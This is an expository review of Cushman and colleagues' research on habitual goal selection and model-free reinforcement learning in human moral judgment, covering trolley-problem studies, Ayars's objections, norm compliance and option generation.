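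People carried out the rewarded goal better than the others, and the advantage outlasted the rewards. The results gave little support to the remaining prediction, that people would find it harder to adapt. Each run of 16 trials used only two of the three rules, so Ballard and colleagues could compare performance on a low-reward rule with and without the high-reward rule in play. Accuracy did not differ, and responses were 1.45% slower with the high-reward rule in play, but only while rewards lasted. People were also no slower to switch away from the high-reward rule than to switch between the other two.

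This may mean only that the experiment was too short or too insensitive. Ballard and colleagues point out that rigid habits are hard to produce in the laboratory, even for simple actions. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce them with extended training in five studies and failed each time. Hardwick and colleagues trained people for four days and found that they fell back on the old habit only when they had to respond within a fraction of a second. People may have such habits but suppress them when they have time.

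A bigger limitation is that nobody in the experiment chose a goal. The symbol indicated the rule on every trial, so the results mainly concern how well people pursue a goal they have been given. The faster start may reflect quicker mental selection of the rule, but it isn't a preference for one goal over another. Ballard and colleagues also allow that people may have learned to value the symbol itself and tried harder when they saw it.

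### Goals, sequences and stakes

Morris's 2022 dissertation comes closer to the original claim. It reports the persistence in goal setting and also finds that people choose chunked action sequences only by planning, which matches his second experiment with Cushman. If both findings hold, people can cache values for single actions and for goals, but apparently not for chunked sequences, at least in these games.

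It isn't clear why. Goals and sequences of button presses are both more abstract than a single press, so abstraction alone can't be what prevents people from storing a value. Morris and Cushman warn against reading too much into the result for sequences, since other experiments might find stored values where theirs didn't. They also note that pressing a button is itself a series of small movements. If people can store a value for a press, they must be able to store values for some sequences. Long practice might turn a pair of presses into something closer to a single action, but a few hundred rounds may not be enough.

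O'Reilly and colleagues make a prediction similar to Kool and colleagues' about higher stakes. They expect habits of any kind only when the stakes are low or time is short. Keramati and colleagues' finding that players planned less deeply under time pressure fits the prediction about time. The extra planning that Kool and colleagues describe on higher-paying rounds fits the prediction about stakes, but it doesn't show that players chose their goals differently. People could respond to higher stakes by planning harder towards a goal they had still picked by cached value.

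The 2015 task could distinguish these possibilities if some rounds paid five times as much and players knew in advance which ones. If higher stakes make people plan which goal to pursue, then after a win on green they should be less drawn to action 3 on a high-paying round than on an ordinary one. If they were drawn to it just as strongly, habit would still be choosing the goal, and the extra planning would only concern how to reach it.

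## Use in Cushman's moral psychology

Two years before the goal-selection paper, Cushman's *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013) used model-free learning to explain moral judgment. It starts from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people say it is right to flip a switch that diverts the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. Few say it is right to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this also kills one person and saves five.

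Psychologists had often explained the difference between the push and switch cases as a conflict between emotion and reasoning. Cushman thought each side of the conflict needed both. Knowing that five is more than one won't move anybody to act unless they also care about saving the five, and the mind must work out what kind of act pushing is before it can trigger a feeling against it. He proposed that the two processes differ in what they assign value to. Planning evaluates outcomes, so it favours sacrificing one person in both cases, whereas model-free learning evaluates acts. Pushing people has usually gone badly, on playgrounds and in films, so it has a negative cached value, while flipping a switch has a value close to zero.

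There is good evidence that people dislike some acts apart from their results. Cushman and three colleagues asked people to perform pretend harms, such as hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Participants' blood vessels narrowed more, a sign of aversion, when they performed these acts than when they watched someone else do them or made similar harmless movements. They knew nobody would get hurt, and if they had been reacting to an imagined injury, watching should have affected them just as much.

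Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman then linked this dislike to moral judgment. They asked people how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, or about seeing a football player break his leg. Dislike of acts like the fake stabbing strongly predicted disapproval of sacrificing one person to save others, even when people did the two tasks two years apart. Dislike of bad outcomes like the broken leg predicted it weakly at best.

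Neither result shows that people learned their dislike from reward and punishment. Cushman makes an exception for the aversion to incest, which he thinks is at least partly innate.

### From acts to aims

The footbridge case also differs from the switch case because the person on the footbridge is a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the person on the side track dies as a side effect. Cushman attributes about half the difference in people's judgments to this, and he explains this effect with hierarchical reinforcement learning. Just as people making a sandwich can learn to value the subgoal of getting bread, they might store a negative value for the subgoal "harm a person", because harming people has usually led to distress and reprimands. Anyone who plans to push the man has to adopt that subgoal, while someone who plans to flip the switch only has to adopt the subgoal of diverting a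 trolley.

This is essentially habitual goal selection, though it doesn't use that name. It predates the 2015 paper and draws on older hierarchical models. The later experiments gave it some support, but they used coloured screens and did not involve harm.

The same idea applies to good aims. If helping people has usually led to something pleasant, "help" acquires a high cached value, and the helper can plan a different way of doing it each time. Cushman extends the idea to rules, since bringing a rule to mind is a mental action that can be rewarding. A poker player might learn to keep "suppress emotions" in mind during a game and drop it over beers afterwards. "Follow the rule" could therefore be a habitual aim even when applying the rule takes careful thought.

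Cushman mentions bringing wine to a dinner party as a custom that could work in more than one way. Imagine three guests who have always brought the same host the same wine. Ann buys it out of habit. Ben has a habit of aiming to bring a gift, and plans what to buy. Carla wants to please the host and works out what would do so. All three then hear that the host's wishes have changed:

| Guest | The host gives up alcohol | The host wants no more gifts |
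|---|---|---|
| Ann, habitual act | Brings wine | Brings wine |
| Ben, habitual aim | Brings chocolates | Brings chocolates |
| Carla, aim chosen by its expected results | Brings chocolates | Brings nothing |

Ben will eventually stop bringing gifts. Suppose bringing a gift has a cached value of 5, arriving with nothing is worth 0, and his learning rate is 0.2. If each awkward reception counts as −1, it takes nine of them to bring the value of a gift below zero. By then he will also be reluctant to give flowers, which he has never tried, because he has been attributing the bad evenings to gifts in general, while Ann will be reluctant only to bring wine.

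Real guests are harder to tell apart because, as Cushman notes, a planner can care about reputation or the law as well as people's welfare. If Carla thinks the other guests will judge her for arriving empty-handed, she will bring chocolates, just as Ben does.

Observers may also take Ben for a planner. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed people someone's route home from work and then opened a shortcut. Of those who had seen the old route taken twice, 94% expected the person to use the shortcut, compared with 86% of those who had seen it taken eight times. People made some allowance for habit, but mostly expected a sensible plan. Gershman and colleagues also hypothesised that people would blame someone less for a harmful act done from habit. If so, someone who plans how to reach a harmful habitual goal might get little of this leniency,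 because the planning would make the whole act look deliberate.

### Intended and foreseen harm

The objection most relevant to habitual aims concerns the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. In *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, Ayars (2016) asks whether learning from reward can explain why people judge some acts wrong even when the results are better overall. She agrees that "harm a person" has probably had worse consequences than "divert a train". But someone who flips the switch to divert the train also knows that a person will die. Cushman can therefore explain why people judge the footbridge case more harshly only if intended harm has a lower cached value than merely foreseen harm.

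That would follow if cached values attached only to aims, but Ayars argues that the 2015 experiments don't show that they do. Players who chose action 1 were trying to reach blue and also expected to reach it. The carry-over to action 3 could therefore come from a value stored for actions that they expected to lead to blue, whether or not blue was the goal. Cushman and Morris had ruled out the possibility that players simply valued the blue state, but their experiments don't rule out this explanation.

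Cushman's own work also makes it hard to restrict cached values to aims. Cushman, Miller and Hannikainen wrote that people can be averse to acts defined by their foreseen consequences. They found that people who more strongly disliked harmful-looking acts were marginally less likely to approve of harm as a side effect, as in the switch case.

Alternatively, intended harm might usually have worse results than foreseen harm. Ayars finds this implausible, since a death is just as bad for the victim either way. Intended harm might be punished more, but a child who grabs something from a shelf, knowing that other things will fall and break, still gets into trouble. People excuse foreseen harm only under narrow conditions, such as when there is no other way to achieve a good that outweighs it. Children seldom meet such cases, so they have little chance to learn the difference from reward and punishment.

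I find no easy way around this for the subgoal explanation.

The objection is less damaging to the rest of Cushman's account, because pushing could still have a negative cached value of its own. It also raises the question of whether players in the 2015 experiment credited the goal. It is natural to suppose they did, because reaching blue was the only reason to press button 1. An experimenter could test this by giving two actions a shared side effect that players expected but didn't want. If a reward after one action made players more likely to choose the other, they would be crediting something besides the goal.

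Ayars also doubts that moral judgments vary with people's experience as the theory predicts. About 90% of people condemn the push, and so do children as young as three. Boys use and watch more violence than girls, so if the theory were right, she would expect men to have learned a stronger aversion to it. But in a study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to accept such sacrifices. People object just as much to using a long pole to push the man, although Cushman predicted that unusual ways of causing harm would seem less wrong.

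The comparison between men and women is weak evidence, because they differ in many other ways and boys may sometimes gain from pushing. Ayars also suggests a possible reply, that a little experience of a kind almost every child gets may be enough to produce the aversion. Nobody can judge that reply without knowing how much experience the aversion requires.

Ayars's remaining objection is that disliking an act is different from thinking it wrong. She imagines Sam, who goes to the same café every morning until an armed robber bursts in. Sam may come to dread cafés, but he won't think their customers are doing anything immoral. She suggests that people must also recognise that an act breaks a moral rule. Cached values could still give the rule some of its force, but the theory would lose much of its simplicity. Cushman's idea that people learn to value applying a rule helps explain why they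 use one, but not what makes the rule moral.

### Why people follow norms

Researchers disagree about why people follow rules of this kind. In *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, Morris and Cushman (2018) restate several influential explanations in terms of reinforcement learning to identify what a norm might change in a person's mind.

In the planning equation, a norm could change *R′*, the reward a person expects, if she comes to dislike unfairness for its own sake. It could change *T′*, the probabilities, if she thinks that breaking the norm is likely to lead to punishment. A norm could also work through model-free learning, by giving compliance a high cached value. These explanations lead to different predictions when she is sure that nobody will find out. Fear of punishment then gives her no reason to comply, but a dislike of unfairness still does, and she may also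 comply out of habit.

Under habitual goal selection, the cached value could also belong to an aim, such as "be fair". Someone with this aim would look for a fair solution even in an unfamiliar situation, where a habit of splitting everything equally might produce an unfair one.

If people comply with norms partly out of habit, they should comply more when they have little time to think. Researchers have tested this in economic games, where players decide how much money to share or contribute. Morris and Cushman are cautious about the results. Ideally, an experiment would also vary whether a norm is present and show that time pressure matters only when it is, but they say researchers have often not done this.

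Time pressure might simply make people kinder. Morris and Cushman think compliance with norms is the better explanation, because people in a hurry are also more willing to retaliate, but they leave the question open. In one study, experimenters tried to instil a norm of competition, and people still cooperated more under time pressure. This may not be evidence for kindness, because the experimenters seem to have failed to instil the norm. Participants' average contribution differed by only about one cent out of forty from that of people who had learned a norm of cooperation.

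Even a clear effect of time pressure wouldn't show that players habitually aim to be fair. In these games, a player usually complies by handing over money, so a habit of giving would lead to the same choice. The framework also doesn't depend on the 2015 result. In 2019, Morris and Cushman listed moral judgment, goal selection and norm compliance as separate applications of model-free learning.

### Which actions come to mind

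People can only choose an action that they have thought of. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that cached values bring a few possible actions to mind, and that people then choose between them by planning. This process, called option generation, differs from habitual goal selection because people make the final choice by planning. The proposal builds on the distinction between cached and planned values, and it could be true even if people never chose goals by habit. In his dissertation, Morris treats option generation and habitual goal selection as separate "habits of thought".

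A simulation shows why a shortlist is useful. An agent has 1,025 units of time and 1,000 possible actions, each of which takes 1 unit to evaluate and 25 to perform. If it evaluates every action, it has time for one excellent choice, whereas if it relies on cached values alone, it can make 41 choices, many of them poor. Evaluating five actions each time takes 30 units per choice, which allows 34 choices. When cached values were an imperfect guide to the situation, the agent earned the most by evaluating between 2 and 12 actions per choice.

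In the first experiment, people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had quickly rejected, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited the situation.

The 185 people in the analysis tended to think of foods they liked, even unsuitable ones. They rated 66% of the foods above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it, compared with 49% and 33% for suitability. The estimated chance that a food came to mind was also about three times as strongly related to general liking as to suitability. The estimate depends on people remembering what they had considered, and liking a food is only a rough measure of its cached value. But *Generating Options and Choosing Between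 Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*, the version that *Psychological Science* published in 2021, reports nine experiments, including this one, with 3,972 participants in total. Across them, people thought of options that had been good in the past, even when past success was irrelevant, and then chose between them according to the situation.

Applying these results to morality is a theoretical step, because choosing dinner isn't a moral decision. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, review research across the cognitive sciences and conclude that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. Serious wrongdoing is usually neither. Someone who can't pay the rent may never think of robbing a neighbour, and so never has to resist the idea. The trolley problem can't show whether people would think of pushing the man, because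 the experimenter has already suggested it.

Cushman had already noted in 2013 that some moral codes forbid impure thoughts as well as acts, and saw a possible connection with the role of model-free learning in controlling what enters working memory. But a cached value reflects how rewarding an action has been, which is a poor guide to whether it is right. A small lie that gets someone out of a dull party is common and usually works, so it should come to mind easily, even for a person who thinks lying is wrong.
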